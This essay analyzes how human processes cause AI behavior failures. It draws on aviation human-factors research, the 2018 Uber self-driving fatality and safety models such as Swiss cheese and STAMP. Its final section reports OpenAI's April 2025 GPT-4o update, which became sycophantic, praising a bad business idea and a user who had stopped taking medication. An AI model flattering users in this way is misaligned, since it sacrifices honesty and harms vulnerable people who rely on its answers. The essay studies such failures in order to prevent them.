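# Process and organizational causes of AI behavior failures

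## Why an operator's error is where an investigation starts

An AI behavior failure is an incident in which a deployed or tested AI system acts in a way that its developer did not intend and would not endorse. For example, a chatbot might praise a user's dangerous plan, or an agent (a model that can operate a computer by itself) might break into a server nobody asked it to touch. Process and organizational causes are the earlier human choices that contributed to the failure, such as which training signals to use, how to test the model, how to interpret the results and when to launch. People blame the model before they look at these choices, because the model produced the words or the commands.

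Psychologists working on aircraft accidents faced a similar question in the 1940s, with a pilot where the model now stands.

### The 460 pilot errors

In December 1945 a unit at Wright Field, the US Army Air Forces' research base in Ohio, began asking pilots to describe a mistake in working a cockpit control, either their own or one they had watched. Paul Fitts, a psychologist, and Captain Richard Jones ran the study. They took only factual accounts of real flights, from interviews and written reports, and by 1947 they had 460. Air & Space Forces Magazine (1947) printed their breakdown that December:

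| Kind of error | Accounts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working one control in mistake for another, or failing to find the right one | 229 | 50% |
| Adjusting a control too slowly, too fast, wrongly or out of sequence | 83 | 18% |
| Forgetting to check, unlock or use a control | 83 | 18% |
| Moving a control the wrong way | 27 | 6% |
| Touching a control without noticing | 24 | 5% |
| Being unable to reach a control safely, or at all | 14 | 3% |

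In half the accounts, the pilot confused one control with another. In 89 of them, he grabbed the wrong lever on the throttle quadrant, which holds the throttle, propeller and fuel-mixture levers. In another 72, he confused the wheel handle with the handle for the flaps, the wing panels that a pilot lowers for landing. A pilot who raises the wheels instead of the flaps after touchdown drops the aircraft onto its belly.

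The quadrant mix-ups are easy to understand from the layouts. From left to right, the levers in a B-25 bomber were throttle, propeller and mixture, while those in a C-47 transport were propeller, throttle and mixture. One pilot on final approach in a C-47 wanted more power but pushed the propeller lever instead of the throttle. He explained that he knew the B-25, so his hand went to the left.

Accident boards filed such cases under "pilot error", which by custom made them a problem for whoever selected and trained pilots, while engineers were responsible for broken parts. The psychologists had accepted this division. Fitts (1947) wrote in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* that his profession had concentrated on choosing and training men for existing equipment. One of the 460 accounts concerns a P-47 pilot on his first combat mission, over Burma, who turned his fuel switch from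 the empty tank toward the reserve and left it halfway. The engine quit and he died in the crash landing. The verdict was "100 percent pilot error", but the man who told the story doubted it because the pilot had been frightened and had thought the switch was all the way over.

Fitts and Jones started from the opposite assumption, that many accidents come from the design and placement of equipment. They estimated that differences between cockpits caused, directly or indirectly, more than half of the control errors. They recommended a standard arrangement of controls, more space between them, and knobs that pilots could tell apart by touch.

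It was an assumption, though, and their method could not have overturned it. Pilots volunteered the stories, nobody counted the flights that went well, and the study recommended new controls without testing them. In *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, a companion report on 270 errors in reading instruments, Fitts and Jones (1947) thought good design should remove most of the errors, but only after a great deal more research. The accounts do support a narrower conclusion. Practically all pilots made such errors, whatever their experience or skill, which is evidence against the idea that a few bad pilots were the problem.

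The best-known evidence that new handles worked comes from separate work by Alphonse Chapanis, recounted in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997). In 1943 Chapanis, then the only psychologist at Wright Field, looked into why pilots of P-47s, B-17s and B-25s kept retracting their wheels after landing. He saw that the wheel and flap controls were side by side and nearly identical, while in the C-47, whose copilots never made the mistake, they were apart and worked differently. As a quick fix, ground staff put a small rubber-tired wheel on the end of one control and a wedge on the other, and the mistakes stopped. However, Roscoe wrote largely from memory and gave no counts. Walsh (2022), in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, says the confusion was "virtually eliminated", also without giving figures.

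The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, reviewed every accidental wheel retraction in its files from 1975 to 1978. Two light aircraft, the Beech Bonanza and the Beech Baron, accounted for most of them. The Bonanza made up about 30 percent of single-engine aircraft with retractable wheels but had 16 of that group's 24 retraction accidents. The Baron made up 16 percent of light twins but had 21 of their 39. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-80-56 through -58* (1980) lists four faults in the two aircraft's cockpits: knobs that felt too much alike, wheel and flap controls in nonstandard places, a bar that blocked the pilot's view and reach, and no guard over the wheel control.

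Per aircraft, that is nearly five times the rate of its rivals for the Bonanza and about six times for the Baron. These rates aren't adjusted for how much each aircraft flew, but the average Bonanza would have had to make nearly five times as many landings as its rivals for use alone to explain the gap, which seems unlikely. A comparison between designs is weaker evidence than a trial that gives one squadron new handles and another only a warning, but it is still decent evidence that the cockpit mattered a good deal.

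### Two views of human error

In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker later named the two attitudes in this story the old view and the new view. On the old view, human error causes accidents, and the investigator's job is to find the bad judgment. Dekker also calls this the bad apple theory, which holds that the system is basically safe and needs protection from unreliable people. On the new view, error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system, and the investigator's job is to find out why the person's actions made sense at the time.

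In his example, a VIP jet pitched violently during descent, killing seven passengers who were not wearing seatbelts. Prosecutors charged the pilots, who had disregarded a warning light and had not switched on the seatbelt sign. But the light had been on for four months, and the operator and its maintenance contractor had kept the aircraft flying. Slowing to below 260 knots would have prevented the oscillations, which the pilots could not have learned from any manual in the cockpit. Pilots of a VIP jet may also hesitate to switch on the seatbelt sign because their employer is among the passengers.

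Safety researchers call the people who act directly on the hazard, here the pilots, the "sharp end". The "blunt end" is the people who set the pilots' tools, goals and limits, including the operator, the maintenance firm and whoever wrote the manuals. The sharp end is much easier to investigate. A passenger's video showed the pilots' omissions, but there is no such footage of the decisions to keep flying, which were made over four months.

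### The argument, and what can be said against it

Set out in steps, the new view runs roughly as follows.

1. People do what seems sensible to them, given what they can see at the time.
2. Their errors therefore follow, in large part, from their tools, tasks and conditions.
3. Replacing the person leaves those conditions in place for the next one.
4. So an inquiry that ends with the person's error has ended too early.

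Step 1 looks false as a general claim about people, since some pilots are drunk and some are reckless. An investigator with enough sympathy might also make any action look sensible afterwards. A defender can treat the step as advice on where to look. Dekker tells investigators that they have not finished if their explanation still depends on someone's negligence or complacency. An investigator who follows that advice may look hard and find only a person who knew the danger and took it anyway, in which case that person's recklessness is the explanation. (A "just culture", which protects honest mistakes but not recklessness, depends on telling these cases apart.) Investigators can guard against too much sympathy by asking whether other people in the same position make the same mistake, as pilots plainly did with the wheels and flaps.

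Tiredness or an old habit may well explain why one Bonanza pilot raised the wheels instead of the flaps after landing, when most pilots who landed a Bonanza that day did not. It does not explain why Bonanza pilots made this mistake so much more often than pilots of similar aircraft, and that higher rate is what lets anyone predict next year's accidents. One objection to step 2 is that the difference must lie in the pilot, since every Bonanza pilot had the same cockpit, but this is right only about the single landing.

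Step 3 needs the most qualification, because replacing or retraining the person can do some good. Pilots differ in skill, so an airline that drops its weakest should have fewer accidents even with bad cockpits. Training helps too. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported in 1995 that Baron pilots were nearly five times as likely as others to raise or lower the wheels at the wrong time, and called this a matter of both training and design. But training has to work for every new pilot, even when they are tired, whereas a guard over the lever stays in place whoever is flying.

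Accident findings still sometimes name only the operator's error. In May 2018, the pilot of a Beech D35, an early Bonanza, reached for the flap switch after landing and retracted the landing gear instead. He told investigators that he had flown other aircraft with the flap switch on the right, where the D35 has its landing gear switch. The NTSB had described this confusion 38 years earlier. Yet its probable cause for the accident, as reprinted in General Aviation News' *Pilot hits wrong switch* (2020), was the pilot's inadvertent retraction of the landing gear, with no mention of the switch layout.

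Treating an operator's error as a symptom raises the question of where an investigation should stop. The engineers who arranged the levers in one transport plane, the C-82, placed them for mechanical convenience, which presumably looked sensible on the drawing board. If the pilot's slip is a symptom, so is the engineers', and the causes could be traced back through the purchasing office to Congress. No stopping point is both principled and useful. In practice, investigators go back as far as the evidence takes them and stop at something that somebody can change. Fitts and Jones stopped at the handles, though the argument doesn't require them to deny that the pilot's hand played a part.

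### Why the early answer feels complete

Dekker gives several reasons why investigators who intend to follow the new view return to the old one. They run short of money and time, and deeper findings may be politically unwelcome. Another reason is hindsight bias, the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was.

In the classic experiment, from *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a sentence giving one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the facts in the account.

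People who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34 percent on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21 percent without the ending and 38 percent with it. Across all four outcomes, knowing the ending raised the probability by 15 to 23 points. The ending readers were given also changed which facts in the account they thought mattered. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they still could not ignore it.

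These people were reading a page of history, and a trained investigator may do better. But the investigator is worse off in one way, because the outcome is an accident and everybody wants to know who should have seen it coming. The warning light in the VIP jet looks like the most important object in the cockpit to anyone who knows that seven people died, but to the crew it was a light that had been on since the previous season.

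### The model in the pilot's seat

*Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the six categories of control error to drivers and computer users and found that their errors were very similar to those of pilots. The categories are not much help with AI, because a language model has no physical controls to operate. But the model is in the operator's position at the sharp end, in direct contact with the user or the server, while a developer's staff at the blunt end decide what it learns and when it is released. Understanding those decisions requires knowing how a company updates a chatbot.

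A chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that a developer has trained on a huge quantity of text to predict what comes next. This first training produces fluent text but does little to teach the model how to behave towards users. The developer shapes behavior afterwards, in post-training, and many updates are a new round of post-training. Typically the model is trained on sample answers, then generates many answers of its own, each of which gets a score, called the reward signal. Training then makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. The scores may come from paid raters, a second model that imitates the raters, automatic checks such as whether a program runs, or users clicking a thumbs-up.

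The developer then tests the new version. In offline evaluation, staff run it on prepared prompts and grade the answers before real users see it. In expert testing, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff use it for a while and judge how it behaves. Then, in an A/B test, randomly chosen users get the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the developer compares averages, such as how often each group clicks the thumbs-up. If the people in charge are satisfied, they release it to everyone. Companies differ in which of these steps they use and in what order. They can also change a chatbot's behavior without training by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation.

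Suppose a released model turns out to flatter people. "The model misbehaved" is true, just as "the pilot raised the wheels" was true, and it is tempting to end the investigation there for the same reasons. Blaming the model takes little effort, meets no objection from the model, and spares everyone at the blunt end, whose earlier decisions shaped its behavior. Hindsight adds to the temptation, because anyone reading the embarrassing conversation knows exactly which line to look at. If the testers saw such a line at all, they saw it among thousands of others that were fine.

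The usual remedy is to train the model again. Suppose a developer removes a model's flattery by adding a few thousand examples of frank answers. If the reward signal still favors pleasing the user and the offline evaluation still has no test for flattery, the fault may well return with the next update, because the conditions that produced it haven't changed. A developer who changes the model but not the reward or the tests has done something close to what the air forces did when they replaced the pilot and kept the same two handles. The comparison is imperfect, partly because a model's tendencies came from training, so retraining a model reaches further than retraining a pilot.

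## What makes a process or an organization a cause

Developers make hundreds of decisions before releasing a chatbot, and most of them have little to do with whether it flatters people. The claim that the reward signal caused the flattery therefore means more than that someone chose the signal beforehand. An investigator needs a way to distinguish the decisions that contributed to the flattery from those that only preceded it.

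### Proximate causes, contributing factors and root causes

A proximate cause is the event closest to the harm, such as a pilot raising the wheels or a model writing a flattering answer. (In law, the phrase means a cause near enough to the harm to support liability.) A company that calls an incident a "misconfiguration" has usually named a proximate cause. A contributing factor is a condition that made the failure more likely or more harmful, though it may not be enough to cause the failure alone. People use "root cause" for the deepest contributing factor, the one whose repair would keep the failure from happening again.

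A condition is a contributing factor if changing it alone would have made the failure less likely or less harmful. Philosophers call this a counterfactual test. Air crash investigators can usually only imagine what would have happened, but AI developers can sometimes find out by training the model again with the condition changed. If a developer does this without a suspect reward signal and the new model flatters people much less, the reward signal contributed to the flattery.

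The test gives the wrong answer when several factors would each have been enough to cause the failure. Suppose a company's offline evaluation has no check for flattery, and its launch rule lets managers release a model whatever the evaluation shows. If the staff add the missing check, the managers can ignore the bad score and launch anyway. If the company tightens the rule instead, the model still passes because the evaluation doesn't check for flattery. Changing either one alone makes no difference, so by the test, neither is a cause.

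Legal philosophers, among them H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and Richard Wright, addressed this problem by counting a condition as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough for the result. In practice, this means changing conditions in groups as well as one at a time. The missing test counts as a cause because adding it would help once somebody had fixed the rule. Checking every group is impractical, since ten suspect conditions make 1,023 possible groups.

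The counterfactual test also counts too many things as causes. The chatbot would not have flattered anyone if the company had never been founded, but no investigator should list the founding as a cause. Some further criterion has to limit the list, and the two objections at the end of this section depend on what that criterion is.

### Four ways a process can contribute

A process can produce a behavior in training, fail to detect it, release it, or fail to stop it after someone notices it. Each of these requires different evidence.

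| Route | In the case of a flattering chatbot | Evidence that would help settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Producing | The reward signal favors answers that please | Train again without that reward and compare |
| Failing to detect | No evaluation prompt would reveal flattery | Run the released model on prompts that would |
| Releasing | Managers launch despite the testers' doubts | Records of what the managers knew at the time |
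| Failing to stop | Complaints arrive, but nobody may bring back the old version | The time between the first complaints and the withdrawal |

Only the producing route explains why the model flatters people at all. The other routes explain why the flattery reached users, how many it reached and for how long. They still count as contributing because the definition covers making a failure more harmful or more likely.

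*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, describes a real case of a process producing a failure. Developers built a model to identify high-risk patients who needed extra care, and used the cost of each patient's past care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not foresee that their choice of measure would introduce it.

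A single decision can both cause a failure and hide it. If a company uses users' approval to train a model and also to judge its launch, the model can learn to flatter users, and the company can miss the flattery because users approve of it.

It makes sense to count an omission, such as a missing test, as a cause even though it doesn't do anything, provided the check was somebody's job or other developers were already making it. Without this limit, every test that nobody has yet thought of would be a cause of every failure.

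### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers the operator, the software and the company in enough detail to judge each of them separately.

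Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no sign of that. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, though the officer was driving at only 5 mph and knew what to look for.

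The software also had problems. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software labeled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and kept switching between labels, later including "bicycle". It discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It never labeled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

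With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software determined that she was directly in the car's path. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The software did not alert Vasquez until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, when it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. It was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash it could no longer avoid.

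These settings are a real example of the trouble with changing one condition at a time. Besides the pause and the rule against braking hard to soften a crash, Uber had limited how quickly braking could build up, so full braking took over a second to reach. Removing only the pause would have sounded the alarm a second earlier but still produced no hard braking. Changing only the rule or raising only the limit would have left 0.2 seconds to brake. In each case the car would have hit Herzberg at close to the actual 39 mph, unless an earlier alarm had helped Vasquez.

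Uber later changed all three, and a rough calculation suggests that the changes would have made the impact much slower. With 1.2 seconds to go, the car was about 22 meters from the point of impact and moving at 19.3 meters per second. Full braking under Uber's settings was 7 meters per second squared. If it had started at once, it would have cut the speed at impact to √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 meters per second (18 mph). Allowing time for the brakes to take hold, the speed would have been somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. A pedestrian is far more likely to survive an impact at that speed than at 39 mph.

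The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on, for 20 ways Herzberg might have walked. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, so 17 out of 20 is probably too high. Even so, Volvo's braking would have given her a much better chance.

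The company's part began in September and October 2017, when Uber went from two people in each test car to one. Until then, one person had watched the road and the other had noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and that the change let it run more cars. GM's Cruise used two people per car in its own tests, Fortune (2019) reported.

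Uber forbade its operators to use their phones and filmed them, but its managers seldom watched the videos unless somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. They retrained nine and fired the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had watched Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had no reprimands and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Since such infrequent checks still found 18 violators, it is hard to treat her as an isolated case, though the checks don't show how common phone use was.

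The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, its term for the main cause. It also listed contributing factors at Uber: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests. This finding is fuller than the NTSB's finding about the Beech pilot who reached for the wrong switch in May 2018, but it still treats the operator's failure as the main cause.

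Prosecutors criminally charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide, in 2020 (Shepardson, Reuters). On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Another Arizona prosecutor had found no basis in 2019 for a criminal case against Uber.

Kroll and colleagues call Vasquez a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system she only partly controls. The term fits in one respect, because researchers have known for decades that people are bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails. But it also suggests that Vasquez could have done little, when she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. Her choice to stream a show and Uber's choice to leave her alone and unmonitored both pass the counterfactual test.

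### Reason's layers of defense

James Reason, a British psychologist, set out the best-known model of such accidents in 1990. An organization puts several defenses between a hazard and the people it could hurt, and every defense has gaps. An accident happens when the gaps line up like the holes in slices of Swiss cheese, so people call this the Swiss cheese model. Some gaps come from active failures, which are errors with an immediate effect, made by people working directly with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers introduced earlier and may go unnoticed for years.

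An investigator who uses the model lists the defenses that should have stopped the hazard, finds out how each one failed, and traces each gap to whatever opened it. In Tempe there should have been at least six:

- software that recognizes a person in the road
- emergency braking by Uber's system
- emergency braking by Volvo's system
- an attentive operator
- a second operator
- supervisors who catch operators using their phones

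Vasquez's inattention was the only active failure on this list. The other gaps were already there when she started her shift, and any of her colleagues would have faced them too.

Kroll and colleagues describe the Swiss cheese model as an older model that assumes failures are random. This criticism is fair to people who multiply the failure rates of several checks as though the checks were independent, when they may share a blind spot. It is less fair to Reason, who traces latent conditions to decisions, because a single decision can weaken several defenses at once. When Uber chose to run more cars with one person in each, it removed the second operator and gave the remaining one more to do.

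The model's main weakness is that it directs attention to missing or broken defenses, but several parts of the system in Tempe worked as Uber had designed them. The sensors reported no faults, and the pause lasted exactly one second.

### Leveson's control loops

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in the early 2000s to model accidents of this sort. It treats safety as a matter of control. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) defines its main terms. A controller is a person, organization or program that acts on a process. It gets feedback from the process and keeps a process model, which is its picture of the process's state. This model is a belief in a person and stored data in a program.

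A control action is unsafe if it leads to a hazard in the circumstances. The controller may fail to act, take the wrong action, act too early or too late, or act for too long or too briefly. Often the cause is missing feedback, which leaves the controller with a wrong picture of the situation.

STAMP has a method for use before an accident, called STPA, and another for use afterwards, called CAST. In outline, a CAST investigation goes like this:

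1. Describe the loss, the hazard behind it and the events, without assigning blame.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what was meant to control whom, and what feedback came back.
3. For each controller, find the unsafe control actions and the reasons they made sense, including any mistaken picture and missing feedback.
4. Look for faults that run across the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes that nobody reviewed.
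5. Recommend changes to the structure.

The NTSB did not use CAST in its Tempe investigation, but the facts it gathered provide much of the information needed for the third step. Any account of how Vasquez and her managers understood the situation is partly guesswork.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Mistaken picture | Missing feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving software | No hard braking before the impact | Herzberg was standing still, or traveling along the next lane | Her earlier positions, lost at each change of label |
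| Vasquez | Began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact | Presumably, that the car would cope | Any alert before the last 0.2 seconds; any alarm when she looked away |
| Her supervisors | Did not correct her phone use | Presumably, that she was a good operator | The videos of her driving, which apparently nobody watched |
| Uber's managers | Took away the second operator | The tablet made the job light enough for one person | A regular check on how attentive lone operators were |

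The table shows that the software and the operator were each other's backup, which a list of defenses can easily miss. The software paused its braking partly so that the operator could take over, but it did not signal to her that the pause had begun. She was apparently relying on the software, and neither had the information it needed. Uber could have made the software more accurate or the operator more diligent without noticing that each relied on the other.

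STAMP has a corresponding weakness. Its control diagram shows who directs whom and can become very large, but it doesn't prompt an investigator to count the independent safeguards or ask which missing one would have helped most. Reason's list makes it easy to see that Volvo's braking was a separate defense that Uber had switched off. The models differ mostly in what a busy investigator is likely to overlook, since a skilled one could find everything with either. The list of defenses is quicker for a first pass, and CAST is worth the extra work when the parts seem to have done what their designers wanted.

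### Attempts to use STAMP on AI

For a chatbot, the developer is a controller, training is a control action and test scores are feedback. If no test covers flattery, the developer's picture of the model is wrong in that respect. The comparison is imperfect because, as Rismani and colleagues point out, developers control the data and the design but not what a model learns from them.

Researchers tried System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on three systems: a statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The steps carried over with some changes, such as allowing for controllers to swap roles. The sepsis model only advises doctors, but if a hospital makes its use compulsory, the model is to some extent controlling them. The analysis also had to allow for the possibility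 that retraining or wider use could change a system's abilities beyond what its safeguards were designed to handle. In all three cases, feedback between teams was missing. For example, model developers used a dataset that another group had assembled earlier and had no way to report problems back.

These findings are plausible but don't establish that the method works better than another. One researcher did the analyses, with review by her coauthors and checks against the literature and with outside experts. Nobody compared the results with those of a different method or waited to see whether the predicted hazards led to harm.

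Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used the same approach to list ways in which people could lose control of an AI system, and tried the list on an imagined intelligence agency that monitors chats with AI agents. They considered only a simple control system already in operation and set aside whether the AI's goals match those of its developers, which leaves out most of the producing route. They cite two other applications of STPA to AI, by Mylius and by Ayvali. All of this work concerns possible future accidents. A CAST investigation of an AI incident that has already happened, with access to the developer's records, would be a harder and more useful test.

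### Where the search for causes should stop

Uber removed the second operator to run more cars, presumably because it had rivals, which in turn had investors. This chain of causes has no natural end, just as the one for the cockpit levers had none, so one objection is that "root cause" only marks the point where someone stopped investigating.

Dekker, in *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, accepts the objection and goes further. He argues that an accident has no single cause, only many factors that are each necessary and only together sufficient, and he advises investigators to stop looking for causes. He is right that there is no single cause. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, and so would Volvo's braking, and nothing about the crash makes either one the root cause. A company may still sensibly decide to fix one factor first because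 the fix is cheap or would prevent many other accidents, but calling that factor the root cause makes a decision about repairs sound like a finding about the crash.

Dekker's advice to stop looking for causes goes too far. He also says that safety improves when people understand and influence how tools, tasks and surroundings lead to error, and anyone who does that is relying on multiple causes.

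The vagueness objection is that organizational explanations fit everything, because someone can blame a bad culture after any accident. Kroll and colleagues list six failings that recur in disasters such as Chernobyl, the Challenger explosion and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rushing, suppression of bad news, the belief that safe parts make a safe system, and the habit of pushing responsibility onto operators. But they chose cases that ended badly. Without a comparison to organizations that rushed just as much and had no disaster, nobody can tell from such a list how much rushing adds to the risk. Dekker himself observes that organizations look messy inside whether or not they are close to an accident.

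The same complaint applies to the NTSB's finding on Uber. The NTSB describes the company's safety culture as inadequate, citing the lack of risk assessment, of oversight and of staff with a background in safety management. It then calls the poor risk assessment and oversight a consequence of that culture. Because it uses the same facts as both evidence for the culture and effects of it, the word "culture" adds nothing to the explanation.

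The facts are specific, however. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing, and no formal safety plan. Anyone with access to the company could have checked each of these before the crash. Kroll and colleagues warn that "culture is not an operating system" for a company to install, but they describe a practice that is just as easy to check. Some internet companies decide in advance how much downtime a service may have, and they delay new features once the service reaches that limit. Managers can usually overrule the limit, but they have to account for doing so afterwards. An investigator can find out whether a company had such a limit, whether the service exceeded it, and who overruled it.

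A stopping rule can meet both objections. Under this rule, a factor counts as a cause if someone could have changed it and there is evidence that it operated in this case. Requiring evidence answers the vagueness objection, and requiring that someone could have changed the factor stops the regress.

In the Tempe crash, the rule excludes some real faults at Uber. The company had no proper policy on fatigue, and it applied its drug-testing policy so loosely that nobody tested Vasquez even after the crash. An account based on culture would count both faults as causes. The rule excludes the fatigue policy because the NTSB found no evidence that Vasquez was tired. It very probably excludes the drug policy too, because a police officer trained to recognize drug use saw no grounds for testing her, although nobody can be certain without a blood sample.

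Removing the second operator counts as a cause. The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and took away a safeguard, and Uber could have kept two people in the car, as Cruise did. Switching off Volvo's braking also counts. Uber's and Volvo's systems were incompatible when Herzberg died, but by that December Uber had changed its radar frequencies, worked with Volvo on which system should have priority, and left Volvo's braking on. On the evidence here, rivalry between self-driving companies does not count, because the NTSB did not link it to the crash and no single person or body could have removed it.

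It is harder to tell whether Arizona's oversight was a cause. The state could have required companies to apply for permission and explain how they would keep operators attentive, but it did not. We don't know whether a state official reading such an application from Uber in 2017 would have objected to a lone operator. The NTSB lists the state's oversight as a contributing factor, but the evidence that it made a difference is much weaker than the evidence about the brakes.

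The rule is biased toward decisions that leave records, such as a staffing change or a software setting, over pressures that people feel but never write down. A company that keeps few records will appear to have contributed less to its accidents, so an investigator should treat missing records as a gap in the inquiry, not as evidence in the company's favor.

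## Release checks that miss a fault, and changes that skip the checks

OpenAI has published an unusually full record of one AI behavior failure. On April 24, 2025, it began replacing GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with an updated version that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please or agree with users even when this sacrificed the truth or their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the answers that users reported. In one, ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. In another, it told someone who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls that it was proud of them. OpenAI began restoring the old version on April 28. Most of what outsiders know about the release comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on May 2.

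OpenAI's usual checks missed the fault in the update. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, failed twice in the same year after changes that skipped xAI's checks. A better test would have helped OpenAI, while xAI needed to make sure that changes went through its checks.

### How OpenAI built the update

Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o. To prepare an update, staff often test many small training adjustments separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate that model for launch. The April 2025 update combined adjustments meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data, among others. One adjustment added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

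Each adjustment had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm when combined. Suppose the main reward signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three adjustments shifts the balance 0.4 points toward flattery. The frank answer still scores higher by 0.6 points with any one adjustment and by 0.2 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.2 points, and training makes flattery more common. A tester who tried the adjustments only one at a time or in pairs would see the frank answer score higher every time.

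OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company reports no experiment to support it, such as retraining without the thumbs signal. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The training may therefore not fully explain the fault.

Testing the adjustments separately was not the mistake, in any case, because OpenAI tested the combined model too.

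### What each check covered

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluation | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluation | Mostly harm by malicious users; also answers on topics such as suicide and health | Presumably a pass, since OpenAI went ahead |
| Expert testing | How the model behaves in hands-on use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
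| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the four checks included a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as launch-blocking, meaning a bad result stops the release until someone resolves it. Those evaluations mostly concerned people who try to use the model to do harm, which doesn't include a user who wants praise for a bad business idea. OpenAI was also extending its tests to hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but had used these more to track progress than to stop a launch.

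The tests on suicide and health are the most relevant to the answer about medication. OpenAI's account doesn't describe the prompts, so an outsider can't tell why these tests didn't detect the problem. One possibility is that the prompts were direct medical questions, while the problem arose when users announced a decision and expected praise.

Memory features also make testing harder. OpenAI found that a user's stored history sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) argues that testing such features would require invented users covering the whole range of normal use, which is close to impossible. In Lambert's view, OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it had extended the accompanying tests.

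The missing sycophancy test fairly easily counts as a cause, because people at OpenAI already knew about the risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, says they should not be sycophantic. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work had not reached the release process. Georgetown Law lists two public collections of test prompts for sycophancy that OpenAI could have used.

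### The decision to launch

OpenAI then had to weigh good metrics against vague complaints from its testers. Some testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in its tone and style, but they had not explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

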